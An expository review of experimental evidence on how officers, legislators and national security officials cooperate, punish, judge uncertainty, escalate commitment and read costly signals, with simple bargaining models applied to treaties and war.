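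Many agreements also require the parties to share a burden, which may make refusal more likely. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that responders demand significantly more when the players divide a loss than when they divide a gain. Proposers were also fairer with losses, which could partly offset the higher demands, but that result was significant only after adjustment for differences in how the experiments were run.

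## Officers, legislators and policy experts in cooperation and treaty choices

The ultimatum game shows whether people insist on a fair share of a bargain, but not whether they keep the bargain when they could gain by cheating. Researchers have therefore also had officers and politicians play the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Politicians and students differ in too many ways for a simple comparison to explain much, so some of the studies below rely on chance, through random assignment or a very close election, to isolate one influence.

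### Swiss officers and their platoons

For *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, Goette, Huffman and Meier (2006) ran experiments with 228 newly promoted male officers in the Swiss Army, who are among the most junior people one could call policy elites. The army picks about a quarter of its recruits for officer-candidate training and promotes about a quarter of those. The new officers take a four-week course in platoons that the army fills at random, and the experiments took place in the third week. The officers spend nearly the whole day with their platoon and choose to spend much of their free time with it too, although four in five know people in other platoons.

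In the first experiment, 116 of the officers played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each had 20 points and either kept them or passed them all to his partner, which doubled their value. If both passed, each ended with 40, and if both kept, each ended with 20. If only one passed, he ended with nothing and his partner with 60. Keeping therefore earned an officer 20 points more whatever his partner did. Each officer knew only his partner's platoon. The payments arrived by mail after the platoons had broken up, so nobody could earn a reputation by cooperating.

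Among the officers, 69% cooperated when their partner came from their own platoon and 50% when he came from another. The army had assigned officers to platoons at random, so the difference can't be due to like-minded people joining the same group. Both rates are higher than the 34% that Dal Bó and Fréchette found in first games among ordinary players, but the payoffs differed and no students played the officers' version.

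The officers seem to have favored their own platoon mainly because they trusted it more. They expected 57% of their own platoon to cooperate and 41% of another. Once Goette and colleagues adjusted for these expectations, platoon membership made no significant difference. This is how conditional cooperators would behave. However, the officers stated their expectations after choosing, so some may have adjusted their guesses to justify their choices. They also underestimated cooperation, by 12 percentage points for their own platoon and 9 for the other.

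A shared label would probably have had less effect than three weeks together. In *The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions* (Goette, Huffman and Meier, 2012), the researchers also grouped 230 other trainees by the last digit of their social security numbers. These trainees cooperated about 10 percentage points more with their own group than with others, roughly half the gap found for platoons. But neither the 10-point gap nor its difference from the platoon gap was statistically significant.

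### Whom officers punished

The other 112 officers in the first study could give up points to punish one player in a prisoner's dilemma, although the game had not harmed them. Each officer had 70 points and could spend up to 10 of them, and the target lost three points for every point spent. The officers decided in advance what they would do for each combination of moves.

Real comradeship led officers to punish defection more heavily, by about 1.4 points, when the victim belonged to their own platoon, but it did not make them more lenient toward defectors from their own platoon. Trainees in the arbitrary groups, by contrast, spent about 1.5 points less on punishing defectors from their own group, and it made no difference to them whether the victim was one of their own.

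Officers showed hostility toward outsiders only when their platoons had something to compete for. In *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment* (Goette, Huffman and colleagues, 2010), another 297 officers played the same games, but each member of the platoon with the highest average earnings in the prisoner's dilemma received a bonus of 20 points, worth 5 francs. A selfish officer still could not gain by cooperating, because passing his points cost him 20 and the bonus was worth at most 20. The researchers also determined the winning platoon before subtracting any punishment, so punishing an outsider could not help anyone's platoon win.

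With the bonus, officers cooperated more with members of their own platoon and about as often as before with outsiders. The gap between the two cooperation rates roughly doubled, to 36 percentage points. Punishment changed much more. The table shows how many extra points officers spent on punishment in each situation when the target's partner had cooperated.

| | Without competition | With competition |
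|---|---|---|
| Extra for a defector from another platoon | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Extra for a cooperator from another platoon | −0.1 | 2.9 |
| Extra for defecting against the punisher's own platoon | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Officers competing for a prize of 5 francs punished outsiders heavily, even those who cooperated. Without competition, a defector could expect to lose the equivalent of 2.8 more punishment points than a cooperator. With competition the difference was only 0.7, so the target had much less reason to cooperate. This antisocial punishment was common in some cities and rare in others in the earlier public goods experiments, but here competing for the prize was enough to produce it among officers of one army.

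This result matters for agreements that rely on the parties to punish violations themselves. If the parties are also competing for a prize, they may penalize some states that have complied. However, the officers could punish privately and without fear of retaliation, which governments usually cannot do.

### State legislators and the table fund

Unlike the officers, who were beginners, the players in Butler and Kousser's *How Do Public Goods Providers Play Public Goods Games?* (2015) already held elected office. They were 37 state legislators from 12 western American states attending a training program for lawmakers in 2012. Butler and Kousser later ran the same games with 31 participants at Yale University.

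Players sat at tables of four or five. Each table had a fund of 100 points per player, and each player could take up to 100. The experimenters then doubled whatever was left and divided it equally among the players at the table. At a table of five, each player gets 200 points if nobody takes anything and 100 if everyone takes the maximum. If one player takes 100 and the others take nothing, that player gets 260 and the others get 160 each. A selfish player therefore takes the full 100.

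| | Legislators | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average taken, all six games | 16.4 | 25.2 |
| Average taken in the basic game | 16 | 24 |
| Average taken after four minutes of discussion | 12 | 9 |

Legislators took less than students overall, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Many legislators left nearly everything in the fund, while a handful always took almost the full 100. Individual legislators also varied less from game to game than students did. Stable differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in legislators' choices and about three-tenths of the variation in students' choices. If negotiators are similarly consistent, it matters a great deal whom each government sends.

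Discussion had a large effect on students but no significant effect on legislators, and the difference between the two effects was significant. Butler and Kousser point out that the legislators were already cooperative, so discussion could improve their behavior less. Yet the students ended up taking less than the legislators did, which suggests that the legislators could have cooperated a little more. Perhaps the generous legislators had nothing left to give and the few who took everything were hard to persuade. Either way, the large effect of discussion in student experiments may not carry over to people who negotiate for a living.

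Private information had more effect on legislators. The fund tripled in some games and grew by only half in others. When a few legislators at a table learned privately that it would grow by only half, they took 39 points more than when everyone knew it would triple. Students in the same position took 27 points more, which was not statistically significant. Butler and Kousser conclude that the two groups reacted differently, but with so few players, the gap between 39 and 27 could easily be due to chance. Legislators also took about 20 points more when the whole table knew about the low growth, so some of the increase probably came from the lower return rather than the secrecy, although this 20-point difference was not significant either.

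Neither legislators nor students took significantly less in the first round when the game might continue than when they knew it would last one round. In the version that might continue, a coin toss after each round decided whether the same table would play again. At a table of five, a player who breaks full cooperation gains 60 points once and loses 100 in every later round if the others retaliate by taking everything. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 37.5% (g/(1 + g), where g = 60/100), and the coin toss made that chance 50%. Beginners in the prisoner's dilemma also respond weakly to the odds of another round. Whichever version they played, the players might also have expected to meet again at another table or after the session.

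Several features of the experiment are reasons to be cautious about the legislators' generosity. The training program did not allow payments to legislators, so everyone played for a public university of their choice, at a dollar per 100 points. A player who cared about public universities in general would have left everything in the fund. The program had also told the legislators beforehand that the session was about building trust and cooperation, while the students heard this only when they arrived. Players could see what each person took, and some of the legislators would soon be working in the same chamber again. Butler and Kousser accept that their design can't show which of the many differences between the groups mattered.

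### Winning office and holding it

Politicians might cooperate because cooperative people win elections, or because office changes the people who hold it. To separate these explanations, Enemark and colleagues (2016) recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election for their study, *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*. Luck largely decides very close races, so the winners and losers should be similar, on average, in ambition, background and character. If they behave differently afterward, the election result is the likely cause.

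The politicians played games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to treat others well or badly depending on how they treat you. A standard example is the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. Enemark and colleagues found that holding office increased reciprocity. The study compared winners with losers, so part of the difference could come from the effect of losing. It also covered only politicians in close races, who may differ from those in safe seats.

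Selection could work in the opposite direction. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, ordinary players elected representatives to play a social dilemma for them. The representatives who won re-election after the first game had contributed significantly less than those who lost. Players generally voted for candidates like themselves. Those who had pledged to be selfish gave 71% of their votes to selfish candidates, and those who had pledged to be fair gave 79% to fair ones. If real elections work similarly, a suspicious public will tend to choose representatives who contribute little, whatever effect holding office later has on them.

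A willingness to return favors helps governments keep agreements, but it can also help officials exchange bribes and cheat the people they represent. In *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues had citizens and actual political leaders in northern Mozambique play a game in which the citizens could send bribes. Selfish players would not exchange bribes in this game, but many participants did. Citizens sent bribes to leaders whom the researchers had observed taking community money, and those leaders were likely to return the favor. Corrupt behavior in the game was linked to trust in an ordinary trust game.

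Politicians may also find it harder than other people to break a promise. *Politicians Institutional Incentives And Citizen Welfare* (2024) reports an experiment in India in which politicians and others divided money and could use private information to their own advantage. The politicians appeared more averse to breaking a promise, while the other participants appeared to care more about being seen. This is encouraging for agreements that no court can enforce, although these politicians were not making promises to a rival state.

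### Choosing which treaties to join

*Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014) examines decisions about whether one's country should join an international agreement. None of the players described so far faced that choice, and all of them dealt with fellow citizens. The 2014 study combined a survey about international trade agreements with tasks that measured patience and strategic reasoning, which LeVeck and colleagues also measured. The participants were 509 university students and 92 American policy elites.

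Patient people were more likely to prefer treaties with many member countries and larger long-term benefits. Some invented numbers show why patience could matter. Suppose an agreement among a few countries is worth 3 a year from now on, while a worldwide treaty is worth nothing for two years and 5 a year after that. Let d be the value today of a benefit worth 1 next year. The small agreement is worth 3/(1 − d) in total and the large one 5d²/(1 − d). The large treaty is better when

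5d² > 3, or d > 0.77.

Someone who values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's should hold out for the worldwide treaty, while someone who values them at 70% should take the small agreement.

Strategic reasoners also preferred larger treaties and were particularly likely to favor ratifying an agreement. An enforcement mechanism made participants more willing to ratify too, but strategic reasoning had twice as large an effect. Strategic reasoners' support for ratification may seem odd, because a skilled strategist should quickly see how a partner could cheat.

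One plausible explanation is that a strategist also sees what would happen next. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, someone who thinks one step ahead notices that the partner can get 5 this year instead of 3 by cheating, and expects the treaty to fail. Someone who thinks further ahead also notices that the cheated side would retaliate, so cheating is a losing move if the agreement is otherwise likely to last.

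Enforcement can reassure the first person without any such reasoning, because a fine that is certain to be imposed and exceeds 2 points makes cheating unprofitable in the year it happens. Enforcement can also discourage a government from ratifying, because it might one day have to break the treaty and pay the fine. The participants were more willing to ratify with enforcement, which suggests that the reassurance outweighed this worry for most of them.

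The link between strategic reasoning and support for treaties could have other causes, because researchers can add an enforcement clause to a treaty but can't change how well a participant reasons. People who reason well strategically may, for example, know more economics and therefore think better of trade agreements. The claim that reasoning mattered twice as much as enforcement also depends on how large a difference in reasoning is used for the comparison.

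The patterns among the 92 elites were similar to those among the students, but the two groups may still want different treaties. LeVeck and colleagues found that elites were more patient than students and reasoned further ahead. If these traits have the same influence in both groups, elites should favor large, long-lived agreements more than students do.

Foresight does not necessarily lead people to favor every kind of treaty, however. It also leads players to defect earlier when they know which round is last, and to doubt the promises of a side that is gaining power. A strategist could support an open-ended trade agreement between stable partners and, without contradiction, oppose an arms agreement with a rival that will soon be the stronger side.

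## Overconfidence and escalation among officials and officers

A strategist's view of a treaty depends on estimates, such as how likely a partner is to cheat or how soon a rival will pull ahead. Someone with sensible goals and good foresight can still choose badly if they are too certain of those estimates. In the largest study of how officials judge uncertainty, nearly all were overconfident. Canadian intelligence analysts, by contrast, were underconfident in their written forecasts.

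### How sure officials are, and how often they are right

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They were attending the US National War College, the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College or the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. About three-quarters were military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. The schools ran the survey as part of their core courses, so in most classes more than 90% of students took part, a response rate rarely reached in research on elites.

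Each survey contained 30 to 40 statements, and the officials estimated the chance that each was true. One statement, for example, was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman collected 63,130 judgments on more than 250 questions.

An official is well calibrated if about 70% of the statements they give a 70% chance of being true are in fact true, and likewise for other probabilities. This can only be judged over many estimates, because any one of those statements could turn out to be false without the official having made a mistake. The officials were overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

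The next table shows how often statements or predictions turned out to be true. It compares the officials with 775 online workers, who took the same survey as one War College class, and with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament.

| Stated probability | Officials | Online workers | Tournament forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

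These officials seem to have been about as overconfident as the online workers, although Hafner-Burton and colleagues had argued that experience makes elites more prone to overconfidence. Friedman has found similar biases among undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*. The tournament forecasters did much better, but they answered different questions and could research their answers.

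### Scoring the officials' judgments

Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Giving a true statement a 75% chance scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625.

Suppose three people each judge ten statements, of which six are true, and each person gives all ten the same probability.

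| Probability given | Score for each true statement | Score for each false statement | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The person who says 60% does slightly better than the one who says 50%, because these statements are more likely to be true than false. The person who says 90% also leans in the right direction, but loses so much on the four false statements that admitting complete ignorance by saying 50% would have been better.

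The officials' average score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.250, the score for answering 50% every time. About one in six did worse than they could have expected from picking probabilities at random. Their judgments did reflect knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their excessive certainty roughly canceled out this advantage. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every judgment.

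### A bias toward believing the statement

The officials made larger errors when they thought a statement was true than when they thought it was false. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, a gap of 33 percentage points, while statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points.

Friedman's wording of the questions could have caused this, so he tested that with an experiment. For example, half of the participants estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to two such questions should add up to 100%, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of them.

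People may find it easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false, or they may tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests the analysts might have done better if they had weighed all the possible uses of the tubes together instead of asking whether Iraq was building a bomb.

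The same bias could affect how governments monitor a treaty. Staff will tend to overestimate the probability that the other side is cheating if a minister asks about cheating, and the probability that it is complying if the minister asks about compliance.

### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested whether warning officials about overconfidence would improve their scores. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been too certain and that almost all would have scored better with more cautious answers. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not read the warning (lower is better).

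The trained officials' answers were an average of 23 points away from 50%, compared with 28 for untrained officials, and this difference accounted for about 91% of their improvement. They had become more cautious, which they could do without getting better at telling true statements from false ones. Their average score was still worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit lasted.

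### What happens when analysts write real forecasts

An official answering a survey in class puts in less effort than one advising on a real decision. Friedman accepts this and describes his results as a measure of intuition. He argues that intuition still matters because first impressions influence later analysis, and because senior officials often decide without much analysis. He notes that leading members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks before the invasion of Iraq.

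He ruled out some other explanations. The bias did not come from asking officials to use unfamiliar percentages, because when they chose from a list of words instead, 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Officials were even more overconfident when they predicted future events than when they answered questions of fact, although the predictions may have been harder.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem. People are usually more overconfident about hard questions than easy ones, so a survey full of surprising facts would make officials look more overconfident than they are in their daily work. Friedman found the same pattern in almost any subset of the questions, but no subset can represent the judgments officials make in their jobs.

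In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied 1,514 forecasts from reports that 15 Canadian intelligence analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Internal versions of the reports gave each forecast a numerical probability, and outside experts later checked what had happened.

The average Brier score was 0.074, far better than that of Friedman's officials. The events were not unusually predictable, since someone who gave their overall rate of occurrence as every forecast would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their main fault was underconfidence. When Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, the typical gap between forecasts and outcomes fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

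Friedman recommends the opposite correction. He advises officials who think an outcome is likely to treat its chances as closer to 60% than 90%. The Canadian analysts would have done worse if they had followed that advice. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018) cautions that warning analysts only about overconfidence may make them underconfident and their reports too vague to be useful.

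The Canadian analysts may have been cautious because they had to defend their work. A manager reviewed each forecast, and the analysts usually consulted other experts before a report went to skeptical readers across the government. They were most underconfident about the hardest and most important questions, as one would expect if they feared being wrong. The review process may also have improved their accuracy. Discussion alone may not be enough to do that, since groups in Kertzer and colleagues' experiments kept many of their members' biases.

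But the analysts had an advantage over the officials because they wrote about their own specialties and could choose what to predict. Mandel and Barnes also left out vaguely worded forecasts and those with unclear outcomes, though adding back either kind alone raised the average score to no more than 0.097. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), they found underconfidence again in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely".

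Careful written forecasts can also be overconfident. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first but became more accurate over time. The safest conclusion is that officials' quick judgments are overconfident and that a good review process can remove or reverse the bias. A negotiating team could therefore have well-calibrated reports and still make overconfident decisions during talks.

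### How overconfidence can prevent a deal

Two sides that would both lose by fighting can still fail to reach a deal if each is too optimistic about winning. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. A simple model shows how much optimism is enough to prevent a deal.

Suppose sides A and B dispute something they can divide, and the winner of a fight would take all of it. A believes its own chance of winning is a, and B believes its own chance is b. Fighting would cost them c and d, as shares of what is at stake. A will accept any share of at least a − c, and B any share of at least b − d. A deal that both prefer to fighting exists only if these minimum shares add up to no more than the whole:

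(a − c) + (b − d) ≤ 1, or a + b ≤ 1 + c + d.

Suppose each side thinks it has a 55% chance of winning a territory worth 100 points. If each would lose 8 points by fighting, whether or not it won, each will accept as little as 47. Their demands total 94, so several divisions would satisfy both. If each would lose only 3 points by fighting, each insists on at least 52. The demands then total 104, so no division would satisfy both. With estimates of 55% each, a deal is possible only if the combined losses from fighting are at least 10 points.

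If one side puts its chance of victory at 30% and the other puts its own at 80%, the problem is the same as if each side said 55%, because the two estimates add up to 110% in both cases.

Overconfidence is dangerous when it leads to mutual optimism, with each side too certain of its own success. If each gave itself a 90% chance of winning, a deal would require combined costs of fighting of at least 80% of the stakes. If each cut its estimate to 57%, the rate at which Friedman's officials were right when they said 90%, the figure would drop to 14%. A government that is 90% sure it would lose may also be overconfident, and it will probably concede too much. But if its rival is 90% sure of winning, their estimated chances of winning add up to 100% and they can easily make a deal.

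The bias toward believing a statement could have a similar effect. Planners on each side are likely to ask whether their own side would win, so the two governments consider opposite versions of the same question. If their answers added up to 110%, as the officials' did on average, they would be in the same position as the two sides in the illustration. But Friedman gives no example in which officials estimated their own country's chances in a war, where patriotism or fear might also affect the answers.

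### Can rational rivals both be optimistic?

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon traced war between fully rational states to the two causes described earlier, private information and commitment problems. Overconfidence is a third explanation for war, and it does not require leaders to judge evidence rationally.

Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in 2007 that mutual optimism cannot explain war between rational states. If a rival is willing to fight, it may know something that makes its chances better than they appear. A rational government should therefore become less optimistic, and so should its rival.

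Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that existing models already show how rational states can end up fighting because their beliefs differ. One way is a trade-off between risk and return, in which a government demands more because the possible gain outweighs the danger of refusal.

Some invented numbers show how this works, and why overconfidence makes it worse. Suppose a government proposes how to divide 100 points with a rival. A weak rival would accept 40, but a strong one would fight for anything less than 50, leaving the government with only 25. Let q be the chance that the rival is weak. Offering 40 is better than offering 50 when

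60q + 25(1 − q) > 50, or q > 5/7.

A government that is rightly 90% sure of its rival's weakness should therefore offer 40, which earns 56.5 points on average and leads to a fight one time in ten. But if rivals who seem 90% likely to be weak are really weak only 57% of the time, the same offer earns about 45 points on average and leads to a fight 43% of the time. The government would have done better to offer 50 and avoid the risk. Overconfidence on one side is enough to cause this kind of failure.

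An official who is too certain is also less likely to reconsider after seeing that a rival is ready to fight. Fey and Ramsay's objection therefore applies less to overconfident officials than to the rational players in their argument.

### Evidence from wargames and secret alliances

In 2006 Dominic Johnson and colleagues used experimental wargames to test the link between confidence and aggression. Players tended to overestimate how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. The players were ordinary volunteers, not officials or officers, so this is evidence about people in general. The experiment also did not assign confidence at random, so confident players may have been more aggressive for other reasons.

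As Friedman points out, "overconfidence" means something different in this work. Johnson and colleagues measured how far people overrated their own performance, while Friedman measured whether they were too certain about facts. Overrating one's own performance is closer to what mutual optimism requires. The two biases may also be strongest in different people, because Friedman found no significant difference between men and women.

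Historical evidence suggests that mutual optimism matters, although its effect is harder to isolate. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* describes a study of secret alliances, which can lead a state to overrate its chances because it doesn't know who will help its rival. Mutual optimism raised the likelihood of conflict from 2.7% to 4.3%, with other factors held constant. In another estimate, raising the sum of the two sides' expected chances of victory from 0.8 to 1.3 increased the likelihood only from 2.6% to 3.1%. That increase is modest in absolute terms, as the bargaining model would predict if both sides usually lose enough by fighting to leave room for a deal. These states also misjudged their chances because a rival had hidden an alliance from them, which can happen to a well-calibrated government too.

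### Status and sunk costs among leaders

Overconfidence can start a conflict, and an unwillingness to accept losses can keep it going. Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action because of what one has already spent. Money and lives already lost are sunk costs that no later decision can recover, so they are not in themselves a reason to continue. Continuing may still make sense for other reasons, for example if it convinces a rival that one will not back down.

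*Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (Renshon, 2015) tested whether the fear of losing status makes leaders escalate. It compared 77 political and military leaders with 64 people from the Boston area who were similar in age, education and other characteristics. The leaders were attending a course for senior executives at the Harvard Kennedy School. Most were high-ranking civil servants or officers, and some of the officers were candidates for promotion to general or admiral.

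Participants first spent a few minutes writing about work. Renshon randomly assigned them to imagine a situation where they might lose status among their peers, one where they might gain it, or a typical day. They then played the "Island Game". Each player controlled half of an island and had 100 soldiers, worth 10 cents each. In each turn, a player could stop and keep the value of the remaining soldiers, or commit up to 15 of them to try to capture more territory. Capturing the whole island would earn $200, but Renshon had set the odds so that players lost ground every turn, and nobody won the prize.

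People who had imagined losing status spent more soldiers on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Renshon attributes the lack of a significant difference to opposite reactions among people with more and less power. After imagining a loss of status, people with little authority at work wasted more money than average, while people with a lot of authority wasted less. Among people who had not imagined losing status, power made no detectable difference.

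Renshon concludes that fear of losing status causes escalation and that power protects people against it. The evidence is only suggestive, because it depends on differences between subgroups in a study of 141 people and he could not assign power at random. Those differences were clearer when he measured authority or feelings of power than when he compared the leaders with the others. Players had to discover that the game was unwinnable, so committing a few soldiers at the start was not necessarily a mistake.

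If Renshon is right, leaders who feel weak and fear humiliation are the most likely to persist in a failing policy. He suggests these could include leaders who believe their country is in decline. A declining side may already have a reason to fight early because it cannot trust a stronger rival's promises. Fear of losing status could then make it harder to stop.

### Legislators and failing programs

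Members of parliament also seem reluctant to abandon a failing program. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) reports on decision tasks given to sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Citizens of the same countries did the tasks online. The results below come from the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

| | Legislators | Citizens |
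|---|---|---|
| Extended a disappointing loan program | 84% | 71% |
| Chose the economic plan described as the status quo | 67% | 64% |
| Chose a gamble when the outcomes were gains | 41% | 36% |
| Chose a gamble when the outcomes were losses | 80% | 71% |

In the first task, a government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses and expected all of it back. After five years it was still short by either $50 million or $200 million. The department in charge wanted another $100 million for one more year, and projected that this would recover both the shortfall and the new money.

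Legislators were clearly more willing than citizens to continue. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to escalate commitment, but there are two reasons to doubt it. First, the size of the earlier loss made no significant difference to legislators: 86% supported the extension after the small loss and 81% after the large one. Second, anyone who believed the department's projection had a good reason to vote yes regardless of sunk costs, because $100 million would bring back $150 million or $300 million. Legislators may have trusted officials' forecasts more than citizens did. That trust could also lead to bad decisions if those officials are as overconfident as the ones in Friedman's surveys.

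The second task offered a choice between 3% growth with a 3% deficit and 5% growth with a 5% deficit, and the researchers varied which plan they described as current policy. Both legislators and citizens leaned toward whichever plan was described as current. Sheffer and colleagues say that legislators did so more, but the difference, 67% to 64%, is too small to be convincing, and the two groups were almost identical in Belgium. A preference for current policy could help an existing treaty survive and also make legislators slow to approve a new one.

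The last two rows come from a well-known problem about responding to a disease outbreak. Participants choose between a program with a certain result and a gamble, described in terms of either the lives they would save or the lives they would lose. The outcomes are the same in both versions, but people gamble much more often when they read about losses. Legislators were about as susceptible to this effect as citizens. A negotiator who sees a proposed compromise as a loss may therefore risk a breakdown in talks over terms they would accept if they saw them as a gain.

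The legislators were also no more patient than citizens overall. The researchers asked both groups to choose between $10 million for a community center in six months and a larger sum in two years. On average, legislators chose to wait once the later sum reached $14.3 million, and citizens once it reached $14.6 million, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By contrast, the elites in the study by LeVeck and colleagues were much more patient than students when the money was their own.

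## How decision makers read costly signals of resolve

In a crisis, officials have to judge a rival's resolve, its willingness to accept losses rather than back down. Words alone are weak evidence of resolve, because a government that is bluffing over a piece of territory wants others to believe it would fight, just as a government that really would fight does. In theory, a government can convey its intentions with a costly signal, an action that a bluffing government would avoid because it would lose too much by taking it.

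The economist Michael Spence set out the idea of costly signals in 1973 with the example of education. In his model, a degree does not make anyone more productive, but employers can still use it to judge ability because less able people find it harder to earn. In 1997 Fearon adapted the idea to international relations and distinguished two kinds of signal. A government sinks costs when it spends money it cannot recover, whatever happens next. It ties its hands when it does something that will hurt it later only if it backs down. A public threat ties a leader's hands because voters may punish the leader for abandoning it, a punishment political scientists call an audience cost.

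Mobilizing troops is the usual example of sinking costs, although Fearon thought pure examples were rare. Mobilization also raises the chance of victory, which makes backing down less attractive and so ties hands.

### When a signal separates the resolved from the bluffers

Suppose a rival has occupied some territory, and a government threatens war unless the rival withdraws. The table gives made-up payoffs for a resolved government and an unresolved one.

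| | Resolved government | Unresolved government |
|---|---|---|
| Rival withdraws | 10 | 4 |
| War | 2 | −6 |
| Government backs down | 0 | 0 |

Without a signal, the rival assumes that the threat is a bluff and stays. A resolved government then fights and gets 2, while an unresolved one backs down and gets 0. Now suppose the government can sink a cost of c, and that the rival will withdraw if this convinces it. A resolved government gains by paying when

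10 − c > 2, or c < 8.

An unresolved government gains by paying when

4 − c > 0, or c < 4.

A signal that costs between 4 and 8 separates resolved governments from bluffers, so the rival can safely believe any government that accepts a cost of 6. The rival learns nothing from a cost of 2, because a bluffer would gladly accept it too.

If the government ties its hands instead, it incurs a penalty only if the rival stays and the government then backs down. Suppose half of all rivals would stay even if they believed the threat, and the penalty for backing down after a public threat is 5. An unresolved government that bluffs can expect 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5, so it does better to keep quiet. A resolved government never backs down, so it avoids the penalty and can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

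A larger penalty for backing down can be dangerous. If the penalty is 7, even an unresolved government would rather fight and lose 6 than back down. Suppose nine in ten rivals withdraw when they see this commitment. Making the threat is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3 to an unresolved government, but one time in ten it fights a war it did not want. Fearon's analysis similarly suggested that tying hands carries a greater risk of war than sinking costs.

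These calculations assume that the rival knows how costly the signal was and infers that a bluffer would not have sent it. Experiments can test whether real decision makers do this.

### What Israeli legislators believed

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Sinking costs and tying hands both affected how resolved the legislators, and members of the public, thought a state was. This is some of the most direct evidence that people with political power understand costly signals roughly as the theory assumes.

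However, the legislators varied considerably in how credible they found the signals. The differences depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. The Knesset has only 120 seats, so any sample of its members is fairly small and could miss a modest effect of experience. Still, the result does not support the common belief that soldiers and veteran politicians are better at telling a real threat from a bluff.

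Such differences can be rational. Suppose 80% of resolved governments and 20% of unresolved ones would send a certain signal. A legislator who at first sees a 20% chance that the rival is resolved should raise it to 50% after the signal, and one who starts at 60% should raise it to 86%. Both have read the signal correctly, but they may still disagree about whether to give way.

A government that sends a signal needs to know who will receive it. A mobilization that convinces one defense minister may fail to convince another, even if the cost and the circumstances are the same. Standard models usually assume that all receivers are alike.

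### Receivers who did not give way

Legislators give nothing up when they rate a state as more resolved in a survey. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) tested whether signals change behavior. In three controlled experiments, Quek randomly gave some senders high resolve and let senders sink costs to deter a receiver. High-resolve senders were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts, but receivers did not give way as the senders expected.

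Quek (2020) found in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that receivers were equally likely to give way with and without the signal. Participants played for money, some online and some in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Even a threat that cost the sender nothing deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory.

The signal cost only 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, but in this game that was enough to separate resolved senders from unresolved ones in equilibrium. Receivers who expected senders to play that equilibrium should have believed the signal. It may have failed because receivers suspected, perhaps correctly, that some unresolved senders would send it too.

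A receiver can also believe a signal and still not act on it. Suppose the rival in the territorial dispute gains 4 by staying if the government backs down, loses 6 if there is a war, and gets 0 by withdrawing. If r is the chance that the government is resolved, staying is better when

4(1 − r) > 6r, or r < 0.4.

A signal that raises the rival's estimate of r from 10% to 35% changes the rival's belief a great deal, but the rival still stays in. The Knesset result, which concerns beliefs, is therefore compatible with Quek's, which concerns decisions.

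The gap between senders and receivers could make a real crisis worse. A government that has made large sacrifices to show its resolve may think its rival has understood the message and chosen to defy it. If the rival is actually unpersuaded, the two could blunder into a war that each expected the other to avoid.

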